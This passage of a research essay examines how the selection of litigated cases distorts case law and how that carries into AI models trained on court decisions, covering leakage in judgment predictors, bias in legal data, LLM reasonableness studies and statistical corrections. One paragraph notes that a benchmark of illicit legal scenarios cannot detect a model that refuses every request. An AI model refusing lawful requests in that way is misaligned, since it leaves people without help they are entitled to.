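Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts that judges have the biases Schauer describes, but thinks ordinary legal method corrects some of them. Before deciding a case, a judge reads earlier ones to find out whether any bind her and to look for analogies. A judge tempted to drop the 24-hour rule would probably find at least one case in which it had protected a tenant. In one of Sherwin's examples, the owner of the land above a cave and the owner of its entrance both claim the cave. Earlier courts had awarded mineral deposits to the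 owner of the land above. A judge who compares caves with minerals has to ask what rule would work for underground property in general, which takes her attention away from the two people in court. Analogies also tend to produce narrow rules, which do less harm when they are wrong.

Sherwin says she has no data and admits that following precedent carries old mistakes forward. Her reply also works better against Schauer than against Hadfield. Reading ten cases instead of one makes the current case less dominant, but all ten reached court in the same way. In the hotel example, the judge would read about ten remote hotels without lifeguards and might become more confident that lifeguards cost $60,000.

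Rachlinski adds weaknesses of courts that Schauer didn't mention, such as a tendency to blame individuals for what their circumstances caused. But he does not think courts make worse law than legislatures overall. Courts in different states answer the same question separately, so lawyers can compare the answers and the bad ones tend to lose influence. Courts also see a problem from more than one side. A dispute over a credit card's low introductory rate may reach court because a customer wants her money back or because the company wants the customer to pay. A legislature usually considers only whether to restrict such rates.

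Courts can also do little more than award money or order someone to act or stop, so they are less likely to build an elaborate scheme around a single story. Rachlinski thinks Congress did that after chemical waste leaked into people's homes in Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. The resulting federal statute on abandoned waste sites suited a place with many homeowners and one solvent polluter. At many other sites, some polluters had gone bankrupt, and the statute imposed excessive costs on the rest. He compares this to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its data so closely that it predicts new data badly.

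The US Supreme Court lacks the advantage of parallel courts, because no other American court can offer an alternative answer to the same constitutional question or reverse the Justices. Rachlinski therefore considers it especially vulnerable to cognitive errors. Schauer had assumed that distortion must be worse in other courts, because the Justices choose their cases with care. If Rachlinski is right, *Sullivan* and *Kumho Tire* come from the court where unusual cases do the most damage, and they are a poor guide to the everyday law of accidents and contracts, which state courts mostly make.

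Schauer and Zeckhauser concede that laws passed after a scandal have the same fault as rules made in court. Legislatures now often name a law after a victim, as with Megan's Law on sex offenders. The Brady Law on guns is named after the press secretary who was shot during an attack on President Reagan, although gun control is mostly aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence. But in their view, a legislature or an agency can make a rule without a vivid case in mind, whereas a court always has one in front of it. Schauer therefore favours making more rules through agencies and expert committees, such as those that revise the federal rules of evidence.

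### Whether the law corrects itself

Individual mistakes would matter less if case law improved over time. Paul Rubin and George Priest each argued in 1977 that selection might improve it, because inefficient rules cause more litigation and so give courts more chances to change them.

A simple model has 600 legal rules, each either good or bad. Every year, people litigate 10% of the bad rules and 2% of the good ones, and the court tosses a coin to decide whether each litigated rule is replaced with a good version or a bad one. The law settles at 500 good rules and 100 bad ones, because ten of each then come to court every year, and five of the bad ones become good while five of the good ones become bad. Five sixths of the rules are good, even though the judges do no better than chance. However, half of each year's 20 decisions concern a bad rule, so the law looks much worse in the law reports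 than it is.

The result depends on the judges being neutral. If they chose the bad version nine times out of ten, only about 36% of the rules would be good in the long run. Miceli (2008) reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of accidents. How efficient the law becomes depends on which cases people litigate, how biased the judges are, and how much weight they give to precedent.

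How the law develops also depends on what judges may do with a precedent they dislike. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) modelled judges who overrule such precedents, and concluded that the conditions for the law to become efficient are "implausibly strict". In a related model of theirs, judges cannot overrule a precedent but can distinguish it by making the outcome depend on an additional fact. The rules then become more precise over time and the judges' opposing biases partly cancel out, so the law improves on average. Real judges both overrule and distinguish precedents, and the models don't show which effect is larger.

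*Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (Hylton, 2005) presents a model in which the legal standard can drift towards the better-informed side even when judges are unbiased and don't intend it. This fits the earlier point that an informed party settles its weak cases and litigates its strong ones, since a long run of deserved victories could gradually shift the rule.

*Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani, 2022) uses formal models to work out when a single case is most likely to distort a rule. A hard case here is one in which the existing rule ignores a fact that makes its result seem harsh. If a tenant pays her rent a day late because she was in hospital, the judge can evict her or stretch the meaning of "on time" for everyone. In the models, distortion is more likely when the case is important, and when the conduct was barely lawful or barely unlawful. A tenant who is one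 day late is therefore more likely to change the rule than one who is six months late. If so, the close cases that are most likely to reach trial in Priest and Klein's model are also among the most likely to distort the rule.

Shahshahani finds that a litigant who chooses cases strategically can lead courts to better rules than random selection would, even if she wants a rule far from the ideal one, as long as she has only modest influence over which cases reach court. *When Hard Cases Make Bad Law* (Shahshahani 2025) applies the theory to the rules on who may sue. Strict rules can distort the law by sending mainly hard cases to the courts that make it.

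Most of these claims about how the law evolves rest only on theoretical models. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) tested one of them, that courts gradually settle on a stable rule, using 461 decisions by state appeals courts between 1970 and 2005 that applied the economic loss rule to construction disputes. Under this rule, someone who suffers only a financial loss normally has to sue for breach of contract and cannot sue for negligence. For example, the buyer of a badly built house could not sue for negligence to recover the cost of repairs if the defects had injured nobody and damaged nothing else.

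The law did not settle over the 35 years, and it developed differently in different states. This counts against the idea that judge-made law reliably converges on one efficient rule, though the evidence covers only one rule in one kind of dispute. It doesn't show that unusual cases were the cause, because biased judges or differences between the states could have had the same effect. The decisions are also a selected sample, and Niblett and colleagues found that plaintiffs' choice of claims influenced how the law developed. If plaintiffs in one state began to bring more claims that fell under an exception, decisions there would depart from the rule more often even if no judge had changed her mind.

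A direct test of Schauer's argument would compare rules that courts first announced in unusual cases with rules they first announced in ordinary ones. Schauer also offers a related hypothesis, that a real case distorts a rule-maker's view more than an imagined one. He calls it testable but says in a footnote that he will not test it himself.

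## What models trained on court decisions show

AI models can learn from court decisions in several ways. An outcome predictor predicts who won a case from a description of it. A general language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, learns from judicial opinions along with a vast amount of other text. Developers could also train such a model further on decided cases, so that it treats the courts' answers as norms for its own behaviour. This is the "case-trained model" in the table.

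| Model | How selection enters | What could dilute it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predictor | It learns only from cases that a court decided and someone released. | Very little |
| General language model | Opinions mostly describe contested conduct, and later texts repeat the prominent ones. | Statutes, official guidance, news, fiction and everyday conversation |
| Case-trained model | Developers pick decided cases and use the outcomes as the right answers. | What the model learned earlier, and any examples of routine conduct that developers add |

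Outcome predictors are the easiest to test, because a court has already supplied an answer for each case.

### What a predictor picks up from a judgment

The UK Employment Tribunal decides workers' claims about matters such as unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several models predicted the results of 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. Each model received a few words describing a claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts, usually about 80 words long. It then predicted whether the worker won, lost or got some other result, such as an order to submit more evidence. The large language model DeepSeek read the judgments to label the training claims, and a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims.

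The best model used three-word phrases and scored 62.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives the three possible results equal weight. Two doctoral students who specialised in employment law had the same information and scored about 51.

The model's lead over the students doesn't show that it understood employment law better. The summaries came from judgments, which judges write after deciding the case, and some still hinted at the result. Reviewers found such hints, known as leakage, in 26% of the test claims, and all but one of the standard models did better on those claims than on the rest. Watson and colleagues then had DeepSeek pick out the phrases that gave away the result, such as "respondents failed to", and it flagged 200 of the model's 5,000.

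| What the model could use | Score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.1 |
| All phrases in training, but not the 200 in the test | 60.9 |
| None of the 200 from the start | 61.6 |

The model could therefore beat the students using only 4% of its phrases, but it lost less than a point when trained without them. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable for prediction if researchers check them for leakage.

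The list of 200 phrases is rough. When a law professor and a doctoral candidate checked 30 of the 5,000 phrases, they agreed on 73% of them, while DeepSeek's labels matched the professor's on only 53%. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", was one the model weighted strongly towards a win for the worker, but it is also part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages. The model may have learned that wage claims often succeed, which a worker could know before going to the tribunal. Some of the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek passed probably also hint at the outcome. The score of 56.1 may therefore include some honest prediction, and the score of 61.6 some leakage.

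In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) suspects a more extreme case of leakage at the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court. Two studies by Sulea and colleagues reported that models could predict the court's rulings with 97% and 98.6% accuracy. According to Zambrano, the court typically introduces an argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it will reject the appeal, and with "alors que" when it will overturn the ruling below. A program could score very well by looking for the words "selon le moyen", without learning anything about French law.

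Leakage is a different problem from selection, because it comes from what judges write about the disputes that reach them. Removing the revealing phrases from a tribunal's judgments does not add the cases of workers who settled. Researchers can avoid much of the leakage by using documents that the parties filed before the decision. Watson and colleagues report that models did worse when Medvedeva and colleagues tried this in 2021 with cases at the European Court of Human Rights, although the earlier documents may also have left out relevant facts. If a court released the opening documents in every dispute, including those that settled, researchers could see what kinds of conduct were missing from its judgments, but not who would have won the settled cases.

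### Different judges and chosen cases

Zambrano's own experiment used 18,937 French appeals court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate, a question on which French law gives judges wide discretion. A language model turned each ruling into a list of facts, such as what each parent had asked for and whether either had a history of abuse. This removes the judge's phrasing but probably not all of the leakage. For example, one item is whether the father is a fit parent, which a judge is more likely to discuss when it helps to justify the result.

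Zambrano trained a separate model for each of 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a pooled model on 11,975 rulings by all the other judges. The best single-judge model had a macro-F1 score of 92.9, compared with 82.6 for the pooled model, but the single-judge models did poorly on other judges' cases. Zambrano concludes that the judge's identity measurably affects the outcome.

The advantage was less consistent than the best scores suggest. In one set of results, five of the 13 single-judge models did worse than the pooled one, and some test sets had fewer than 70 rulings. Judges may also have received different cases. Of two judges who sat in Lyon, one placed the child with the mother in 75% of rulings and the other in 65%. The difference may reflect their views, but they also served in partly different years and may have heard different kinds of family dispute.

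Both explanations are a problem for someone who wants to learn French norms about custody. The 13 judges made 37% of all the rulings, so a model trained on the whole set would give a lot of weight to their habits or the peculiarities of their cases. French courts decide about 100,000 such cases a year, according to a figure Zambrano cites, so the roughly 10,500 appeals decisions collected for 2007 to 2017 would be about 1% of the total. The database may lack some appeals, but most judges' records have no gaps over time, which Zambrano takes as a sign that the missing decisions are not a systematic problem. This is some reassurance about missing appeals, but even a complete set of appeals would leave out parents who accepted the first ruling or never needed one.

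At the US Supreme Court, the choice of cases alone can make a predictor look accurate. Zambrano points out that always predicting a win for the petitioner, the side that asked the Court to hear the case, is right nearly 68% of the time, because the Justices tend to take cases in which they see grounds for reversal. Of six computer models in Zambrano's review, five were right between 69.6% and 75% of the time, perhaps two to seven percentage points better than this rule, which requires no knowledge of the case. The exact gain is uncertain because the studies cover different periods and the petitioner's success rate changes over time. The sixth model's reported accuracy was 92%, on a sample of unclear size.

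Always predicting reversal would usually be wrong outside the cases the Court hears. In the earlier invented example of 4,000 petitions, this rule would be right in 60% of the cases the Justices heard, but would match their view of only 10% of all the decisions they were asked to review.

### Why testing on other court cases does not help

Researchers usually check a model with a held-out test, in which they train it on some cases and measure how well it predicts the rest. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training cases. It can't reveal a selection effect, because the same settlements, rulings and publication decisions filtered both sets of cases.

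A held-out test can give the worse of two models the higher score. In the earlier example of 200 dismissed workers, an email about the worker's age raised the chance of winning from 20% to 80%, but settlements hid most of this effect in the 120 cases that courts decided. The table compares two simple rules for predicting who wins.

| Prediction | Correct in the 120 decided cases | Correct in all 200 disputes |
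|---|---|---|
| The employer always wins | 83% | 50% |
| The worker wins if there is an email | 71% | 80% |

A researcher who had only the decided cases would choose the first rule. That rule leaves out the most important fact in the dispute, and for a worker deciding whether to sue, it does no better than a coin toss. A larger test set of decided cases would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong choice. Kastellec and Lax could measure this kind of error in their simulation only because they had also made up the outcomes of the unselected cases.

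Researchers can sometimes examine what a filter removed. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tests whether models can recognise when a French judgment applies an article of the Civil Code without citing it. OpenAI's o3 model selected the passages for this test and might have rejected good examples, so legal experts reviewed 100 of the rejected passages. They found no good examples, which implies that at most about 3% of the rejected passages were good. Researchers can do the same for settled disputes only if someone has kept the files, as the malpractice insurers did.

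Researchers can more easily deal with a filter that changed on a known date. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which examines whether language models would make fair judges, includes a separate analysis that leaves out cases filed before 2014. In January 2014, a new rule required Chinese courts to put most judgments online. Excluding the earlier cases should make the sample more representative of what the courts decided, but it doesn't correct for disputes that never reached a judgment or judgments that courts later took down.

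Information that improves a model's accuracy can also conceal selection effects. Suppose a lawyer accepts only clients with strong evidence and wins 80% of her cases. A model given lawyers' names will learn that her involvement predicts success, even if any competent lawyer would have won the same cases. If lawyers then use the model to decide whom to represent, they will turn away people whose claims have rarely succeeded, and the next set of decisions will contain even fewer such claims.

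Unusual claims that deserve to win could disappear in this way. In *Elisa B. v. Superior Court* (2005), a woman sought child support from her former female partner for twins conceived during their relationship. The California statute referred to a mother and a father, and no earlier case had the same facts, so a model would probably have rated her claim weak. She won in the state's highest court, which reasoned by analogy from several kinds of family.

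### What researchers mean by bias in legal data

Sargeant and Magnusson's *Bias in Legal Data for Generative AI* surveys the types, sources and possible effects of bias in legal data, and argues that developers who use case law need to examine it more critically. But "bias" covers several problems, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

Sargent and Weber (2021), in *Identifying biases in legal data*, use "representation bias" to mean that a data set contains too many or too few people from some social group. They used criminal records from Cook County, Illinois, to compare a model of a "typical" judge with models that had to treat demographic groups more equally. They also discarded cases at random until both outcomes, such as release with and without an upfront payment, were equally common. In one comparison for drug cases, this reduced the gap between two groups' rates of predicted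 favourable outcomes from 6.8 percentage points to 1.9.

This kind of balancing can make a model treat recorded defendants more equally, but it doesn't add people whom the police never arrested or prosecutors never charged. It also deliberately changes how common each outcome is, so a model trained on a balanced set will get the base rate wrong unless its developers correct for the discarded cases.

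### What language models infer about ordinary conduct

A general language model can learn about routine conduct from sources other than case law, but the law influences many of those sources too. Freilich (2025), in *Law as a Lamppost*, argues that legal rules determine which data are public, often by accident. Companies' securities filings are the largest public source of contracts, so software that learns from them may work poorly on a contract between a plumber and a homeowner. Property sales are public records but leases usually aren't, so there is much better data on foreclosures than on evictions. Freilich also reports that patent text is the largest component of C4, a large collection of web text that developers use to train many language models.

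Adding more legal text will therefore help only if it covers the conduct that court decisions leave out, as some of it does. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) offers training material that includes definitions from federal regulations and answers to questions people often ask government agencies. Someone who asks an agency how to comply with a rule usually has no dispute with anyone, so these answers may describe routine conduct better than more court opinions would. The administrative rules in the collection by Henderson and colleagues could help similarly.

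Two sets of experiments give some idea of what language models have learned from this mixture. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated a study in which Jaeger asked people to judge how negligent someone was for not taking a precaution. The scenarios varied whether 90% or 10% of people took the precaution and whether it was cheap or expensive. Legal textbooks emphasise the cost of a precaution and treat common practice as only one piece of evidence. Jaeger's participants instead relied mostly on common practice, which changed their judgments by 5.0 points on a 21-point scale. Cost changed them by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

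Arbel gave the scenarios to seven language models, often with instructions to answer as a particular person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner. Each answer came from a fresh session, so a model could not adjust it to match an earlier one. Common practice changed the models' judgments by 9.7 points on average, and cost changed them by 4.4. Common practice had the largest effect on six of the seven models, as it did on people, so the models had evidently learned more than the textbook rule.

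But the models exaggerated both effects, and cost had about four times as much effect on them as on the human participants. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or that Jaeger's study was too small to detect a real effect in people. Selection in case law may also have influenced the size of these effects, but the experiment can't separate it from the other possible causes. The scenarios also stated how many people took the precaution. A model that has to estimate this number, and has learned mainly from accidents that led to lawsuits, may get it wrong.

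In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 language models 25 questions about everyday quantities, 20 times each, without giving any such background. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave the amount they considered reasonable, while the others gave the ideal amount. The models' answers were usually within the range of the human ones but varied much less. The table shows some of the median answers that differed most.

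| What is a reasonable amount? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

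On these questions, the models were more lenient towards governments and companies than people were. Models that had learned from lawsuits to overestimate how often conduct is illegal would be expected to set stricter limits than people do. Patel and colleagues describe the leniency as a general tendency, but their full results are more mixed. The models tended to set lower limits than people did on a technology company's data breaches, a builder's unexpected costs, and a city's fee for a permit to demonstrate.

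The leniency could come from published opinions, which tend to favour defendants, but a simpler explanation is that the models may have taken numbers from statutes, while the people surveyed relied on their sense of what was fair. US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, and the models may have repeated that figure. Nearly all of their answers about a landlord's notice before entering a flat were 24 hours, a common period in tenancy laws.

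Of the two, the survey comes closer to testing routine conduct, but it asked how much of something is reasonable, not whether a particular act is lawful or how often people break a rule. The human answers are only a rough benchmark, since the participants came from an online survey platform and may not know how long a criminal case takes to prepare. Neither Arbel nor Patel and colleagues varied the models' training data, so how much of any difference between the models and people is due to case law can't be determined from their results.

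### Teaching a model norms from cases

The risk from selection is probably greatest when developers deliberately use decided cases to teach a model how to behave. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 disputes, a model trained on the trials would get nearly four doubtful examples for each clear one, even though clear disputes outnumbered doubtful ones by more than five to one. The model might already have learned from earlier training that most conduct is easy to classify. How much of that it would retain depends on the training method and on whether developers also include ordinary cases.

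Developers could make the same mistake when they test such a model. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) uses scenarios from court judgments to test whether language models help users break the law. Judgments are a sensible source because they describe offences people actually commit. But illicit scenarios alone can't show whether a model is too suspicious, since a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Developers would also need lawful requests that look similar, such as a landlord asking how to remove a former tenant's belongings after giving proper notice, and court judgments are a poor source of those.

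Researchers could test the effect of selection directly by training copies of the same model on different sets of decisions. One copy might learn from a court's published opinions and another from everything its judges wrote, or one from appeals and another from trials. Researchers would then ask each copy about routine conduct and compare its answers with lawyers' answers, since no court would have supplied any. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan observe that a legal AI tool is relatively easy to evaluate when its output can be compared with lawyers' labels, as when it sorts requests for advice by area of law. Lawyers should agree about most routine conduct, so this kind of comparison should work for it.

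None of the four main experiments described here did this. Zambrano's comes closest. Its models were trained on different sets of decisions from the same legal system and did not transfer well from one set to another, so models trained on published and unpublished decisions would plausibly differ too. But the sets differed by judge, and all the training and test cases were appeals, so the experiment can't show how such models would evaluate the arrangements of parents who never went to court.

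## Ways to correct for the missing cases

A researcher who knows how cases went missing can sometimes correct for them arithmetically. More often she doesn't know, and has to make assumptions or look for information outside the decisions. The statistical corrections below are ordered from those that require the most knowledge of how cases went missing to those that require the least, and their answers become less precise in that order.

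### Counting the rare cases more heavily

Inverse-probability weighting divides each observation by its chance of entering the sample. If only a quarter of some group ends up in the sample, each member who does can stand for four people. *Comparison of methods for assessing effects of risk factors on disease progression* (Zhang, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for medical data that cover only people who already have a disease. The table applies the method to the trials in the earlier example of 10,000 disputes.

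| Type of dispute | Trials | Chance of trial | Weight | Estimated disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly lawful | 70 | 1% | 100 | 7,000 |
| Doubtful but lawful | 200 | 20% | 5 | 1,000 |
| Doubtful but unlawful | 120 | 20% | 5 | 600 |
| Clearly unlawful | 14 | 1% | 100 | 1,400 |

The weighted trials correctly show that plaintiffs deserve to win 2,000 of 10,000 disputes, or 20%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 33%.

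In practice nobody knows the chances in the third column. Suppose defendants settle nearly every case in which they are clearly in the wrong, so that only 0.25% of those disputes reach trial. The 14 trials in the last row would then represent 5,600 disputes, and plaintiffs would deserve to win 44% of all disputes. The court's records would be the same. A count of all disputes would reveal the difference, since there would be 14,200 instead of 10,000, but no one keeps such a count.

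Large weights also make an estimate unstable. If 20 clearly unlawful disputes had happened to reach trial instead of 14, the estimate for that row would rise from 1,400 to 2,000. In a hospital study, *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* (2026), weighting raised one estimated rate of positive results from 8.01% to 11.06%, and limiting the most extreme weights brought it down to 8.61%.

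A more serious problem arises when settlement depends on who would have won. In the example of the 200 dismissed workers, courts decided 25 of the 100 cases with an email about the worker's age, so each gets a weight of four, which restores the correct number of cases with an email. But workers won only 5 of the 25, so the weighted sample has 20 wins and 80 losses. If courts had heard all 100 cases, workers would have won 80. The right weights are 16 for a win and 1 for a loss, because employers settled 75 of the 80 cases they would have lost and none of the others. The researcher can't find those weights without knowing how the settled cases would have ended in court.

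*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) states that when an outcome's value affects whether it is missing, the chance of observing it generally can't be determined from the observed data. It proposes using AI-generated measurements as extra information. In litigation, a model might read the complaint in each settled case and rate the claim's strength. If the model learned to rate claims from decided cases, however, its ratings could bring back the original bias.

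If every employer with an email settles, the researcher has no cases with an email to weight. The method is undefined when the chance of observing a case is zero, as *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* explains for clinical trials, and a larger sample doesn't help. The researcher could study only employers without an email, but that would answer a different question.

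### Modelling which cases settle

The economist James Heckman developed the most common alternative in the 1970s. It uses one equation to model which cases enter the sample and another to model their outcomes, and allows unrecorded facts to affect both.

In an invented example, two courts receive similar disputes over dismissals. One holds trials within six months, and 40% of its disputes reach trial. The other takes three years, and only 10% reach trial because few people will wait that long. Workers win 35% of trials in the fast court and 20% in the slow one. If the delay has no effect on who wins, the difference must come from which disputes settle, which suggests that the strongest claims settle first. A researcher can then estimate how often workers would win if every dispute went to trial.

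In the two-step version, the researcher first uses the facts of each dispute and the court's delay to estimate its chance of reaching trial. She then fits a model to the outcomes of the tried cases, adding a term calculated from that chance. The term represents unrecorded factors that led the parties to go to trial, such as a weak witness. With the term included, the estimated weights of the recorded facts should apply to all the disputes.

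The method requires a factor that affects whether a case goes to trial but not who wins. Delay may not qualify, because witnesses forget, which can affect who wins. Going from 40% of disputes to all of them also requires an assumption about how the unrecorded facts vary, usually that they follow a bell curve. The researcher needs the facts of the settled disputes too, though not their outcomes. Hylton and Kim (2023), in *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations*, say that such data are rarely available outside a few areas, such as medical malpractice. They find that most studies of court opinions now acknowledge the selection problem but don't correct for it.

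Hylton and Kim propose a method that needs only appeals opinions. It builds the decision to settle into the analysis of damages. In their model, a dispute reaches an appeals decision only if the damages, v, satisfy:

v > (the two sides' costs of the appeal) / (the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning − the defendant's)

This is the Landes-Posner-Gould condition rearranged, assuming that settling costs nothing. If an appeal costs the two sides $1,500 together and their estimates differ by 25 percentage points, only disputes over more than $6,000 reach a decision. Researchers can't observe this threshold, which varies from case to case, so Hylton and Kim estimate it together with the damages. They look for the values that make the observed awards most probable, given that any award below its threshold would be missing.

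To predict the threshold, they use facts that can usually be found even in old opinions. The number of lawyers and the length of the opinion are proxies for the cost of the case. Their proxies for how far the two sides disagreed are whether the plaintiff won at trial, whether the defendant was accused of personal fault or sued for someone else's, and whether the dead person was allegedly to blame.

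They tested the method on 136 Louisiana appeals decisions from 1901 to 1950 about people killed through someone else's fault. An ordinary regression found that courts awarded $4,006 more for a white victim than for a Black one, after accounting for the victim's wage, occupation and sex and whether a widow with children survived. With the correction, the estimated gap was $6,152, compared with an average award of $6,872.

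Missing cases could hide part of such a gap. Suppose claims for Black victims are worth $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and claims for white victims are worth $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000. The averages differ by $4,000. If every claim below $3,000 settles, the average for Black victims among the remaining cases rises to $5,000 and the gap shrinks to $3,000, so the courts would look less discriminatory.

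The direction of the correction is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. Only about 21 of the victims were Black. The method assumes that disputes continue because of disagreement rather than private information, that the parties think only about the current stage of the case, and that the unrecorded influences on awards and thresholds follow bell curves. At least one award in the sample was zero, which, if the condition is taken literally, could not pass any positive threshold. Hylton and Kim call the application largely a "proof of concept", and they have no settled cases to check it against.

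### What one can say without assumptions

A researcher who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still calculate the lowest and highest possible share of disputes that plaintiffs deserved to win. In the example of 10,000 disputes, plaintiffs won 134 of the 404 trials, and no one knows how the other 9,596 disputes would have ended. The share is 1.3% if plaintiffs would have lost all of those and 97.3% if they would have won them all.

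Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defends this approach, known as partial identification. The width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes, here 96 percentage points. More trials would narrow it only if they made up a larger share of disputes. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful. The bounds are more useful where courts decide most cases. In Chang and Hubbard's Taiwanese data, courts decided 76% of lawsuits, so the range would be 24 percentage points wide.

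The same method gives bounds for the weight of a fact. Among the 100 workers with an email, 5 won and 75 settled, so between 5% and 80% would have won if every case had been decided. Among the 100 without one, 15 won and 5 settled, so the range is 15% to 20%. The email's effect on a worker's chances could therefore be anywhere from a 15-point drop to a 65-point rise, so the decided cases alone don't show whether it helped.

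Manski narrows such wide ranges by adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see how much each contributes. Few people would dispute that an email about a worker's age never helps the employer, and assuming this removes the negative part of the range. If lawyers could also review the 9,596 untried disputes and agree that 6,930 were clearly lawful, the upper limit for plaintiffs would fall from 97.3% to 28%. Many readers would accept these assumptions even if they would not accept a bell curve for facts that nobody recorded.

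The assumption that would give an exact figure is much harder to believe. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that a researcher gets such a figure by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. Anyone who treats a set of decisions as a fair sample makes an even stronger version of this assumption, usually without stating it.

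### Finding the missing cases

Better records can replace the assumptions used to correct for missing cases. Earlier sections described the main kinds of records, each of which covers a different part of the missing cases.

| Source | What it adds | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Court dockets | Every lawsuit filed, the motions in it and often how it ended | Disputes that never became lawsuits, most evidence and most settlement terms |
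| Unpublished rulings | Routine applications of familiar rules | Settled cases and rulings without written reasons |
| Insurance files | Evidence and payments in claims that settled or failed | People who never made a claim and disputes that no insurer covers |
| Settlement records | What the parties paid | Why they paid it and who was in the right |

Unpublished rulings are the easiest to add to an AI model's training data because they are already text in the same form as published ones. Dockets contain little that a model could learn a norm from, but they show how many cases of each type there are for each opinion, which researchers need to know to weight the opinions.

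Insurance files come closest to covering all the missing cases, as the malpractice studies showed. They are also the hardest to get, because insurers keep them confidential and they contain private details such as medical histories. Insurers also write them to manage claims, not to give a neutral record of what happened.

A researcher can correct for the missing cases with a random sample of them. In the example of 10,000 disputes, suppose she draws 400 of the 9,596 untried disputes at random and asks lawyers which side should have won each one. About 19% of the untried disputes involve unlawful conduct, and an estimate from a sample of 400 will usually fall within four percentage points of that. Combining the sample with the trials would put the share of all disputes that involve unlawful conduct at roughly 16% to 24%, whereas the trials alone left a range of 96 points. A small random sample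 of untried disputes is therefore more useful for estimating this share than a very large collection of decisions.

The lawyers' opinions would not be verdicts, and the lawyers might disagree with each other. In the malpractice study, two reviewers agreed only moderately about whether a doctor had made an error. The method also requires a list of hidden disputes to sample from. Siegelman and Donohue had one because every lawsuit has a docket number, but no one has a list of customers who slipped in a shop and went home without making a claim.

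### Texts written for ordinary situations

Some legal texts address people who have no dispute. A statute that requires landlords to give 24 hours' notice covers the 99,000 uneventful visits as well as the few that lead to a lawsuit. A model trained on it doesn't have to infer the rule from 60 unusual cases.

Model jury instructions, which are standard explanations of what jurors must decide, can be especially useful because they list every condition of a rule, including the undisputed ones that a model may not learn from lawsuits. Restatements, published by the American Law Institute, summarise judge-made law as numbered rules with short illustrations. They are based on court decisions, so some of the selection in case law carries over, but they also include basic rules that nobody has litigated for years.

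Agency guidance and companies' compliance manuals are closer still to daily life. A shop's manual may require staff to check the aisles every half hour, a detail that an appeals court is unlikely to spell out. But a cautious company may require more than the law does, so a model that treated every manual as a statement of the law would set the standard too high.

Kolt and colleagues suggest legal knowledge bases for each jurisdiction, which developers would update regularly and an AI system could search while it works. Such a collection could hold all of these texts but would still leave hard questions open, because general rules need more detailed ones before anyone can apply them to individual cases, as *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) notes. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this for consumer policies on refunds,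 warranties and claims. They wrote requests that a language model sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and asked three people to judge 40 of them from the written policy alone. The policy did not directly decide the answer for 35 of the 40.

These texts also don't show how often people follow them. Where the speed limit is 30, everyone might drive at 28 or everyone might drive at 38, and it takes a traffic counter to find out which. For other rules, it might take a survey or random inspections, in which an official visits shops whether or not anyone has complained.

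### Cases that people choose

Developers who want a model to learn from cases can assemble their own instead of relying on those that litigants happened to bring. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to do this and tried its early stages on questions people might ask an AI system about the law.

The project began with 33 questions, many of them from r/legaladvice, an online forum where people describe their legal problems. One came from the owner of a mobile game company that sold its users' data. In workshops, 20 legal experts discussed what would affect the right kind of answer, such as whether any of the players were children. The language model GPT-4 then wrote versions of each question that varied these factors. In the last stage, members of the public rate possible responses, from a refusal to a detailed answer, and improve the cases.

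A repository like this records how an AI system should respond, not who should win a lawsuit, and its selection effects also differ from a court's. People can post on a forum without paying a lawyer or proving anything, so the questions include many that would never become lawsuits, though people with no worries don't post. Feng and colleagues looked for questions on which conflicting values could affect the answer, which favours hard cases. But they warn that ambiguous cases, and cases whose outcome people don't much care about, may make weak precedents. Routine cases would be easy to add. GPT-4 can write them as readily as hard ones, and they should need fewer human judges because people will mostly agree.

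Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, chose precedents at random instead of looking for hard cases. They used records of comments that moderators of three Reddit communities had kept or removed, and ratings of how toxic two groups of people found social media posts, and took 10% of each set as precedents. For each new comment, a program found the 15 most similar precedents, a person or a language model marked the relevant ones, and the most common decision among those became the answer.

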